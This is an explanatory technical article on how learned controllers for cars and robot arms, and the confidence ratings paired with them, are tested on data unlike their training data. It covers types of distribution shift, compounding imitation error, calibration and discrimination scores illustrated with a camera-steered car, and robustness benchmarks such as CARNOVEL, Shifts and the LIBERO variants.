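# Testing Learned Controllers and Their Confidence Ratings on Data Unlike Their Training Data

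## What is a confidence rating, and what does a change in the data do to it?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained model that turns sensor readings, and sometimes written instructions, into actions such as steering a car, flying a drone or moving a robot arm. Engineers often pair it with a confidence rating, a number that estimates how likely the controller is to succeed or stay safe in a single decision, at a given moment or over a whole task. A supervisor or another program can use this number to decide whether the machine should carry on, slow down or hand over control. Engineers develop both the controller and the rating from data gathered under particular conditions, then use them under conditions that differ at least slightly. The controller may perform worse under the new conditions, and it takes separate evidence to show whether its rating drops when that happens.

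Suppose a small car steers itself round a track by camera. Its builders recorded a person driving it in daylight and trained a neural network to reproduce the person's steering from the camera images, a method called behaviour cloning. Daylight on that track is the car's source distribution, the conditions from which its training data came. The target distribution is the conditions in which the car has to run afterwards, such as at dusk or with a worn steering motor. A rollout is one complete run, ending in a finished lap or a crash. If the car finishes 95% of its rollouts in daylight and 60% at dusk, the transfer gap is the difference, 35 percentage points.

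*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a real car of this sort, a small racer called the DonkeyCar, and describes it with three functions. An observation function turns the car's state (its position, heading and speed) into a camera image. The controller turns the image into steering and throttle commands. A dynamics function turns the state and command into the next state. Each command therefore affects the next image, and engineers call this a closed loop. An image classifier has no such loop, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph.

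### What the number is about

The narrowest ratings concern a single action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes training schemes that compute a confidence for the current state and call in a human expert whenever it falls below a threshold. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies large robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and produce actions. It computes a rating from the action outputs but checks it against success at the whole task, which can be much less likely than success at any single action. For example, if a car's run takes 1,000 steering commands, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, and any error ends the run, the car finishes only about 37% of its runs.

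Other ratings cover a fixed period of time. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use recent images to predict the chance that a camera-driven car will stay on the track for the next k frames. The later DonkeyCar predictor of Mao and colleagues uses only one image to estimate the chance that the car will be safe k steps later. Its estimate applies to one fixed controller, so it already accounts for that controller's future commands. Such estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the moments rated 80% turn out safe. They should also discriminate, meaning that they rank successful runs above failed ones.

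A rating can also apply to a rollout in progress. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability that a robot arm's current attempt will succeed, given the instruction and all its sensor data so far. Before the arm moves, that data is a single observation. The estimate changes during the attempt, which matters in handling objects because many failures show only after the arm has started.

### Competence before the task starts

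The broadest ratings are made first, when someone has to decide whether to send the machine at all. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) breaks this kind of rating into five factors, in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its example is a doughnut delivery truck that plans a route through a road network while a motorcycle gang chases it for its cargo. The truck's software contains a model of the roads, the gang's movements, the reward for arriving and the penalty for getting caught. It also contains a solver, the algorithm that works out a plan from the model.

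Outcome assessment is the factor closest to an ordinary forecast. The software simulates its plan many times inside the model and compares the results with a minimum acceptable score. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, take the ratio of the expected margin above that minimum to the expected margin below it and rescale it to between −1 and +1. Solver quality compares the truck's own planner with a slower, trusted one, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means the two do equally well. Model quality measures how well the model fits logs of real runs. Alignment quality measures how well the software's goals match what the dispatcher wants. Past experience is the record of earlier attempts, including other machines' attempts at similar jobs.

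If fuel becomes expensive, the gang may stop chasing the truck and instead wait at junctions that are hard to escape. Israelsen and colleagues give this change as an example of information missing from the truck's model. The outcome score would then be wrong, and its computation couldn't reveal the error because every simulated run would use the gang's old behavior. The solver score would still be correct, since the truck's planner would still match the trusted one against that old behavior, but it would no longer be useful. The rating for model quality should fall, but only once the truck has logs of encounters with the gang's new behavior. The rating for past experience would be too high, although reports from another truck could correct it. The alignment rating would remain accurate because the dispatcher's goals haven't changed. It would be the first to fail if the dispatcher began to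 care about saving fuel or avoiding potholes.

The scores respond to changes that someone has written into the model. On a map of 13 junctions, planners that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner. On a map of 45 junctions, planners with about the same search depth did much worse than it, and the solver score dropped accordingly. The scores fail when the model leaves out a change. The two factors with fully worked-out computations, outcome and solver, are also the two that assume the model is correct. They are still useful when it is. Israelsen and Ahmed report that in a simulated delivery game with 255 paid participants, people who saw either score or both made better decisions about when to dispatch the truck.

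Although a camera-steered car usually has no explicit model that could become outdated, its confidence rating still depends on an implicit one, because the daylight recordings determine which images go with which outcomes.

### What counts as a shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines it first for a single prediction. Training examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input x and correct output y. A shift has occurred if test examples come from a different joint distribution. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when a drone's vision model learns from daytime pictures and flies at night. In a label shift, the mix of correct outputs changes, as when a pedestrian detector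 moves to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the process that links inputs to correct outputs changes.

A controller acts, so its joint distribution needs more terms. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of interaction as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

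where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The factors on the right stand for where the machine starts, what its sensors deliver, how its software picks actions, how the world responds, and what counts as doing well. A shift is a change in at least one of them. The definition turns on the mechanism and not on how the data look. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce new images all the time without any shift, whereas a switch to two cells per step is a shift.

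For the car, the most familiar changes, such as darkness, blur or a dirty lens, affect the camera image but not the right steering for a given bend. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) calls such changes visual and contrasts them with behavioural changes, which alter the right action.

A change in how the machine responds to commands is harder for the rating to detect. If the steering starts to pull slightly to the left, the first camera image is the same as it would have been in training, so a rating computed from that image alone is also the same, although the chance of a safe lap has already fallen. Mao and colleagues tested steering bias and delayed processing on the DonkeyCar, along with darkness and blur. They had expected a measure of image unfamiliarity to miss the steering and timing faults, but it caught most of them, because the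 faults pushed the car off its usual line until the images became unfamiliar. However, a small car's movements on a track quickly change what its camera sees, and the measure detects the fault only after the driving has deteriorated. The software can also change, for instance when engineers store the network's numbers at lower precision to fit a cheaper chip. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison had tested such a change.

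Task demands shift when the definition of success changes, for example, when the car must now keep to the left-hand lane or carry a cup of water without spilling it. The road, camera and motors are the same, but a rating built on the old definition still estimates the chance of the old kind of success. The remaining source of change is other agents, and the truck's gang is a typical example. Similarly, a rival driver who learns to block the car changes what follows from each of its commands. Wibowo and colleagues note that the classification of this change depends on viewpoint. It is a change in how the world responds if we treat the rival as part of the car's environment, but a change in one driver's policy if we describe both drivers together.

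Two changes can cancel each other out in the sensor data. In an example from the same taxonomy, a machine starts 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera shows left and right correctly. After the change, it starts only 30% of its runs on the left, and the camera image is mirrored. The machine observes "left" 70% of the time both before and after, so no statistic of the starting images could reveal the change. The joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely, though, and the machine's first movement may reveal this because it will appear mirrored.

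### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning minimises error on images from the human's driving. Once the car drives itself, its own mistakes determine which images come next. If it takes a bend slightly wide, the next image shows the track from an angle the human driver never had. The network has no training example from that angle, so its next command is more likely to be wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A controller that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's images can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if the errors were independent. One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because the training error doesn't limit how many of the remaining steps go wrong after that mistake. With ε = 0.001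 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes can be 10 instead of 0.1. In some problems, the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T. The growth is roughly linear if the expert also labels the situations that the controller gets into, provided that a good driver could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

The theoretical worst case is worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of compounding error back to 1988 and notes that the problem is milder when the controller picks from a discrete set of actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a simple, smooth controller's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially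 with the length of the run. This holds even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two possible machines that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, and any simple controller that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. In their simulation of such a system, the learned controllers did better at first than random commands or no commands, but worse in the end.

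That system was deliberately designed to be hard. In the same work, controllers that commit to several actions at a time, or that draw actions from a flexible probability distribution, did better in the simulation, and sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth in error even for plain behaviour cloning. Because of this growth, the car's error on a folder of dusk photographs is a poor guide to how well it will complete laps at dusk. A dimmer image that makes each command only slightly worse can make the car fail many more laps than its error on the photographs would suggest. The confidence rating was trained on the same daylight images, so the dusk views are unlike its training data too.

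### The dispute over "out of distribution"

Researchers disagree about whether this drift is itself a distribution shift. Gammelli and colleagues call it covariate shift because the images in use no longer match the training images. Wibowo and colleagues do not use the term when the controller's own learned behaviour has changed the data but no mechanism has changed.

The phrase "out of distribution" (OOD) is even looser. Sinha and colleagues observe that it has no precise, generally agreed definition and that authors often leave its meaning implicit. Part of the problem is that data can only be OOD relative to some reference dataset. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* allows the reference to be any dataset, from everything a controller ever trained on to the narrow set used for its final tuning. For example, if a car's network is trained on millions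 of internet pictures, some taken at night, and then on daylight laps, night scenes are OOD relative to the laps but not relative to all its training data.

People also disagree about what the phrase is for. On one view, it means that the test data as a whole come from a different population than the training data. The other view, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, concerns the inputs on which a particular model can be trusted. The two views can classify the same input differently. Low sun straight into the lens may occur in one daylight lap in a thousand, which puts it inside the training distribution, but the car may still crash because it had too few examples. Dusk may be well outside the training distribution and do no harm. An OOD detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the source data, would pass the first and flag the second. A failure predictor, which estimates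 whether the current rollout will fail, should do the opposite. The second view is more useful for deciding whether to let the car run, but it requires measuring performance as well as how unusual the inputs are.

### Four cases

Performance can hold or fall under a shift, and the rating can move with it or not.

| | Rating stays high | Rating drops |
|---|---|---|
| Performance holds | The rating follows: the car drives on as before | The rating does not follow: a false alarm |
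| Performance falls | The rating does not follow: overconfidence | The rating follows: a fair warning |

Overconfidence is the dangerous error because the car leaves the track while its rating is still at the daylight level, so nobody slows it down or takes over. Mao and colleagues report that modern predictors are usually overconfident under shift, and Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

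Even when a warning is correct, the car loses the lap, or at least the time a person takes to step in. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. This is difficult with a steering fault, which shows up in the images only after the car has begun to wander.

False alarms get less attention because they don't cause crashes. But a false alarm can stop a car at dusk when it could have driven well, and bring a human out to help for no reason. In training schemes that call an expert whenever confidence is low, every false alarm takes up the expert's time. A rating that dropped at every unfamiliar image would never be overconfident about one, but it would be useless for deciding when to drive. Over time, a supervisor who repeatedly sees the rating collapse in harmless conditions also has good reason to ignore it. Israelsen and colleagues list disuse, along with misuse, among the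 harms that follow when people cannot tell where a machine's competence ends.

Testers can't tell from a steady rating at dusk whether the car is driving well or badly. Only by counting finished laps can they confirm even the harmless case, in which performance and rating both hold.

Many real results don't fit neatly into one cell. If the car's success rate drops from 95% to 40% and its average rating drops from 95% to 80%, the rating has fallen, as it should, but a supervisor who intervenes below 75% would still let the car run.

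## How is the quality of a confidence rating scored?

Comparing the average rating with the success rate, as in that last case, is only a rough check. Ratings that are too high on some runs and too low on others can still average out to the success rate, and the average doesn't show whether the failed runs had lower ratings. Testers use several scores to detect these faults, all computed from each run's rating c and its outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

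Suppose the camera-steered car finishes 90% of its laps in daylight, its source condition, and 60% at dusk, its target condition. Each lap gets two ratings before it starts. Rating A is always 0.90. Rating B is 0.95 on every lap the car will finish and 0.70 on every lap it won't. No real rating separates the outcomes this cleanly, but the contrast shows what each score measures.

### Four scores

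The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between rating and success rate. Testers sort the runs into groups with similar ratings and compute

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |s_g − c_g|

where N is the total number of runs, and n_g, s_g and c_g are the number of runs, the success rate and the mean rating in group g. Rating A puts every lap in one group, so its ECE is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0 in daylight and |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30 at dusk. Rating B makes two groups. The laps rated 0.95 all succeed, which is a gap of 0.05, and the laps rated 0.70 all fail, which is a gap of 0.70. The ECE is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.115 in daylight and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.31 at dusk.

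By this measure, A beats B in daylight and roughly ties with it at dusk, although only B ever distinguishes a good lap from a bad one. ECE is low whenever ratings match success frequencies, even if every run gets the same rating. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this on an image classifier with 85% accuracy. They replaced all its confidence values with a single number, its accuracy on held-out images. Its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, well below what three standard correction methods achieved, while its negative log-likelihood (explained below) more than doubled. The robot-arm study *VLAConf* includes a similar constant baseline, which has an ECE of 0.017 but cannot rank failures.

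The Brier score is the mean squared difference between rating and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A rating of 0.90 scores 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If a run's true chance of success is q, the expected score for a rating of c is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when c equals q. Statisticians call such a score proper, because forecasters can't expect to improve it by giving a number other than their best estimate. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, but a poor score doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

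Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is also proper:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident errors more heavily. A failed run rated 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum. At a rating of 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still only about 1, but the NLL penalty is 9.2, and at a rating of exactly 1 it is infinite. Two of the correction methods that Chidambaram and Ge tried had infinite NLL for this reason. NLL therefore exposes a few extremely overconfident failures well, but a single run can dominate it, and its value may depend on how close to 1 the software allows a rating to get.

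AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_success > c_failure) + ½ P(c_success = c_failure)

Under Rating A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under Rating B, the AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged, so B would still score 1 if its two values were 0.02 and 0.01.

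AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are, so a monitor can score well even when most of its alarms are false. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that predicts whether a self-driving car's planned path will come within a metre of another road user. About 8% of the plans did. For one planner, the monitor's AUROC was 0.90, but when its threshold was set to catch 70% of the dangerous plans, only 37% of its alarms were correct.

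| | A, daylight | A, dusk | B, daylight | B, dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean rating | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.051 | 0.198 |
| NLL | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

### Splitting the Brier score

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the Brier score as the sum of three parts:

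Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Let s be the overall success rate and s(c) the success rate among runs with rating c. Miscalibration is the average of (c − s(c))². Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is the average of (s(c) − s)², so it is large when runs with different ratings have very different success rates. Uncertainty is s(1 − s), which depends only on the outcomes.

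The split follows from the expected-cost formula above. Among runs with the same rating c, the average cost is (c − s(c))² plus s(c)(1 − s(c)). The second term is the variance of the outcomes within that group. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) explains that the average variance within groups equals the total variance, s(1 − s), minus the variance between groups, which is the discrimination term. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) showed that every strictly proper score, including NLL, splits this way.

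At dusk, Rating A's Brier score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33 and Rating B's is 0.198 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.198. B has the larger miscalibration, but engineers can remove all of it by replacing each rating with the success rate observed at that rating. B's 0.95 becomes 1 and its 0.70 becomes 0, so its Brier score falls to 0. A's 0.90 becomes 0.60, so its ECE falls to 0. But A's Brier score falls only to 0.24 and its AUROC stays at 0.5, because the replacement can't separate runs that all have the same rating. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves in general that, for proper scores, calibration error is exactly the loss that the best possible post-processing could remove.

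Repairing the two ratings also requires different data. Engineers could refit B on daylight laps alone, because its ratings of 0.95 and 0.70 correspond to the same outcomes at dusk as in daylight. Refitting A would require dusk laps, because its daylight ratings need no correction.

The uncertainty term complicates any comparison between source and target. A's Brier score rises by 0.24 at dusk, but only 0.09 of the increase is miscalibration. The other 0.15 arises because outcomes are less predictable at a 60% success rate than at 90%, and it would remain even if the rating had correctly dropped to 0.60. If the car failed 90% of its dusk laps, the uncertainty term would return to its daylight value. A rise in the raw Brier score therefore doesn't show whether the rating has got worse or only the controller has. This probably explains part of a pattern in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action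 Models*, where the Brier score and NLL rose with the task error rate in all four families of robot controller, while ECE clearly did so in only two.

Uncertainty equals the Brier score of a constant rating set to the true success rate, so it can be used as a benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is lower than this benchmark. At dusk the benchmark is 0.24, and only B scores lower, although A and B have nearly equal ECEs.

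Some corrections reduce miscalibration but worsen discrimination. Resin re-examined one that a published study had recommended for image classifiers. It replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin and skips the usual step of making the probabilities add up to 1. That study compared methods by a form of ECE and found this one the best. On a standard set of small images, Resin confirmed that miscalibration fell to about a seventh of its original value, but the Brier score more than doubled and the error rate rose from 5% to 11%.

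### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the rating. A calibrated rating lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Rating A gives a single point, which lies on the diagonal in daylight and drops straight down at dusk. Rating B gives two points, one slightly above the diagonal and one far below it. At dusk neither point moves, and only the number of laps behind each one changes, which the points don't show. For weather forecasts, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) adds a histogram of how often forecasters issued each probability. Such a histogram would show the change.

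Chance alone moves points off the diagonal when there are few runs. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes consistency bands, which mark the range in which the curve would probably fall if the rating were calibrated. A point outside the band is evidence of miscalibration, while smaller deviations from the diagonal may be noise.

The shape of the diagram also depends on how testers group the ratings. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses isotonic regression to determine the groups from the data. The algorithm orders the runs by rating and merges neighbouring groups wherever the success rate would fall as the rating rises. This makes the diagram more stable and means testers no longer choose the groups arbitrarily, but it assumes that a higher rating never goes with a lower chance of success.

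### Risk-coverage curves

A supervisor who can take over some of the laps needs to know how often the car will fail on the rest. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases the system keeps and selective risk as the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the supervisor takes over more cases, starting with those the system is least confident about.

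Out of 100 laps at dusk, 40 fail. If a supervisor using Rating B takes over 20 of the laps rated 0.70, 20 of the remaining 80 laps fail, a risk of 25%. If the supervisor takes over all 40, none of the remaining laps fail. Under Rating A, the supervisor has no reason to choose one lap over another, so the expected risk is 40% at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this kind of flat line as its baseline. It also reports how many cases the software can keep while staying under a chosen error limit. With a limit of 5%, the car can drive the 60% of dusk laps rated 0.95 on its own under Rating B, and none under Rating A.

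Constant ratings can also cause errors in the software that draws these curves. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found an existing implementation that treated cases with equal confidence as separate decisions, which added random noise to the curve. Because Rating A gives every case the same confidence, its whole curve would be noise.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but this is a poor way to compare source and target. B ranks the laps perfectly in both conditions, yet its area rises from 0.005 to 0.09 because the car fails more often at dusk. Subtracting the area of the best possible ranking brings B to 0 in both conditions, but A's remaining area rises from 0.09 to 0.31, although A is equally uninformative in both. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) warns that even this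 "excess" area depends on overall accuracy.

### How the measurements go wrong

The ECE values in the example depend on putting ratings of 0.95 and 0.70 in separate groups. If testers put all ratings above 0.5 into one group, B's mean rating at dusk is 0.85, and its ECE is 0.25 instead of 0.31. In daylight, its ECE falls from 0.115 to 0.025 because slight underconfidence on the successful laps offsets severe overconfidence on the failed ones. There is no standard grouping. Mao and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width for their DonkeyCar racer, and *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* mostly used 12 groups with equal numbers of runs.

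Using more groups reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer runs in each group. Since ECE adds up absolute gaps, random gaps accumulate instead of cancelling, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is therefore above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 500 runs in 12 groups and ratings that are all correct and close to 0.90, the expected ECE is about 0.04. With 48 runs, it is about 0.13, which is more than B's daylight ECE. The noise also increases as the success rate approaches 50%. If the 500 ratings are all correct and close to 0.60, the expected ECE is about 0.06, so ECE can rise slightly from source to target even when the rating has followed the change exactly. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of groups with the least bias grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration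 Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived an optimal number from upper bounds on the bias. When comparing two conditions, it helps to use the same grouping rule and similar numbers of runs in both.

Counting video frames overstates the sample size. Mao and colleagues tested their ratings on 22,253 frames from changed conditions, but these came from only 37 driving sequences, and the frames with delayed processing came from five. Consecutive frames were nearly identical, so they kept whole sequences together when they divided their data from normal conditions into training, calibration and test sets. Otherwise, near-copies of test frames would have ended up in the training set.

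The same problem affects error bars. Xiong and colleagues computed theirs by resampling whole driving scenes from the 150 available, with replacement, and recalculating each score 2,000 times. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests models that predict what happens next in a video, used 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Resampling videos instead of trials made its intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. At that ratio, the 27,000 trials give about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. The DonkeyCar study's error bars leave out the variation between laps and show only the spread over five random splits of the calibration data. The uncorrected rating doesn't use that data, so its spread is 0.000, even though new laps would have changed its score.

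Averages over several conditions can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 5 of every 100 laps take place in fog and all 5 fail, while 90 of the other 95 succeed. Rating A's overall ECE is still exactly 0, even though every lap in fog had a 90% rating. *VLAConf* reports a milder real case. Under changed lighting and changed instructions, one robot controller usually succeeded but its rating had a high NLL, which its developers attribute to a small number of overconfident failures.

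Pooling affects AUROC differently, because a rating can score well just by being lower on harder tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task. It can help decide which tasks to assign to the agent, but not when to interrupt an attempt. In the paper's larger datasets, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, whereas stopping attempts early became worthwhile at roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

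Changing the mix of conditions can reverse which of two ratings looks better. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a rating that ranks perfectly within each of three groups but gives some groups higher values than others regardless of outcome. They compare it with a second rating whose AUROC is 0.71 in every group and mix. The first rating scores higher in each group and on an equal mix of any two (0.75), but lower on an equal mix of all three (0.67). The researchers also found reversals among real ratings. In 66 of 595 pairs of uncertainty measures for a language model, one measure scored higher on each of four tasks but lower on some mixture of them.

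Every score also depends on when the rating is made and how far ahead it predicts. For safety 5 frames ahead, the DonkeyCar predictor's AUROC was 0.986 under normal conditions and 0.834 in darkness. For safety 50 frames ahead, it was 0.897 under normal conditions and 0.547, barely above chance, in darkness. A test limited to short horizons would therefore have missed most of the loss caused by darkness.

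For robot arms, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. The rating came from the probability of the next action, which can stay high after the arm has failed beyond recovery. The halfway point is known only after the run ends, because it depends on the run's length. Averaging a run's ratings into one number avoids the need to choose a moment to score, but as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* explains, the score then applies to that average and not to the sequence of ratings a supervisor would see.

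### The minimum to report

Testers should give the following for the source and the target separately, and for each condition within the target:

- The number of independent runs and the number that succeeded. Intervals for this and every other figure should come from whole runs or scenes, not frames.
- The mean rating, which shows the direction of any error when set beside the success rate.
- ECE, with the grouping rule and the number of runs per group.
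- The Brier score with its three parts, and NLL with any cap on the ratings.
- AUROC within each task, alongside any pooled figure.
- The share of runs that the machine keeps at its working threshold, and the failure rate among them. The threshold should come from source data and stay the same on the target.
- The moment of the rating and the period it covers.

The figures at the working threshold, here 0.75, are the closest to what a supervisor experiences. Rating A keeps every lap in both conditions, and the failure rate rises from 10% in daylight to 40% at dusk. Rating B keeps 90% of the laps in daylight and 60% at dusk, and none of the laps it keeps fail.

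## How is a test on shifted data built, and how far does performance fall?

The comparison of daylight and dusk laps assumes that the car never trained in the target condition. Well-known tests of learned controllers have often lacked such a condition. In the CARLA Challenge, a contest in the driving simulator CARLA, entrants could train their software on the same traffic scenarios used in the test. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that the contest therefore didn't measure robustness to a shift, and they built a driving test that did.

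### Early driving tests

The CARNOVEL test uses controllers that learned from recordings of the simulator's autopilot in one town. Each controller drives ten times along each of 27 routes with features such as roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. Two existing controllers had completed almost every run in a second ordinary town, but at the roundabouts they completed 8% and 20% of runs. A variant of the weaker one completed none, even though it read the exact state of the road and traffic from the simulator instead of using a camera, so poor vision can't have been the whole problem.

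Filos and colleagues also built a controller from several networks trained on the same recordings. For each possible path, it takes the lowest score given by any network, then chooses the path for which that score is highest. It completed 42% of the roundabout runs and 87% of the runs with unusual turns. To test the rating, they recorded each controller's uncertainty four seconds before 50 crashes. Disagreement among the networks gave a useful warning, but a single network's score did not. CARNOVEL tests both performance and the rating in a closed loop. But it can't show which feature of a roundabout causes the failures, because a new road layout changes the images, the correct steering and the traffic at the same time.

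The driving dataset in *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving cars of the technology company Yandex. A model receives the first five seconds and predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go in the next five. It is trained on dry days in Moscow. Developers can check it on data from three other places, and the final test uses data from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with rain and snow no longer excluded. For an ensemble of five behaviour-cloning networks, the average distance between predicted and actual paths was 26% larger in the two new cities than in Moscow. The uncertainty scores distinguished the new cities from Moscow barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic is hard to predict everywhere, so uncertainty is high in Moscow too.

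Testing on held-out cities is close to what a company faces when it expands, because differences such as rain and unfamiliar streets occur in their natural combinations. This also means the results can't separate the effect of one from the other. The Shifts models only make predictions and aren't run in a closed loop, so the test doesn't measure how small errors grow.

### Changing one factor at a time

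To find the cause of a drop in performance, testers need to change one factor at a time, which is easiest in simulation. Most of the recent tests for robot arms modify LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large controllers that follow written instructions, succeed on more than 95% of LIBERO's own test runs. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that those runs involve almost no shift, because they repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds, and only slightly different starting positions.

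*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models with a matched design. Each model attempted 40 unchanged tasks from five random seeds, then repeated every task and seed with each of 22 changes at each of three strengths. This gave 200 clean rollouts and 13,200 altered ones per model. The goal and the definition of success stayed the same. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% on clean runs to between 40% and 63% on altered ones. Two models that scored 94% and 95% on clean runs were nearly nine points apart on altered runs, with the 94% model ahead.

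Pairing also lets testers count how many runs switch from success to failure and how many switch from failure to success. Both can happen, so the shift may change the outcome of many runs even if the net drop is small.

A test meant to change one factor can accidentally change another. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks that alter seven factors, including the camera, lighting and object layout. *MiniWAM* (2026) describes removing fragments of file names from the instructions of these variants. Without that step, a variant meant to test only a new camera angle would also give the controller an odd instruction.

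Comparing two whole benchmarks gives weaker evidence than comparing matched runs. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a controller that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. The paper also cautions that the categories of change differ in difficulty and composition, so the gap doesn't establish what caused the failures.

### Corruptions and altered scenes

Synthetic corruptions, such as blur or noise added to the camera image, are easy to produce, exactly repeatable, and adjustable in steps. When Chen and colleagues added motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its clean success rate under mild blur, 29% under medium blur, and 2% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every level. A test with mild blur alone would have made the two look similar. Irrelevant text in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate almost to zero even at the mildest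 level, so the model's breaking point for this corruption must lie below the tested range.

A severity curve can't show how often a real camera would produce each level of blur. Its meaning also depends on how the testers define the levels. Fei and colleagues sorted their variants into five difficulty levels by the success rates of four controllers, so success falls from level to level partly because of the sorting. Their curve doesn't show how many degrees of camera rotation a controller can tolerate.

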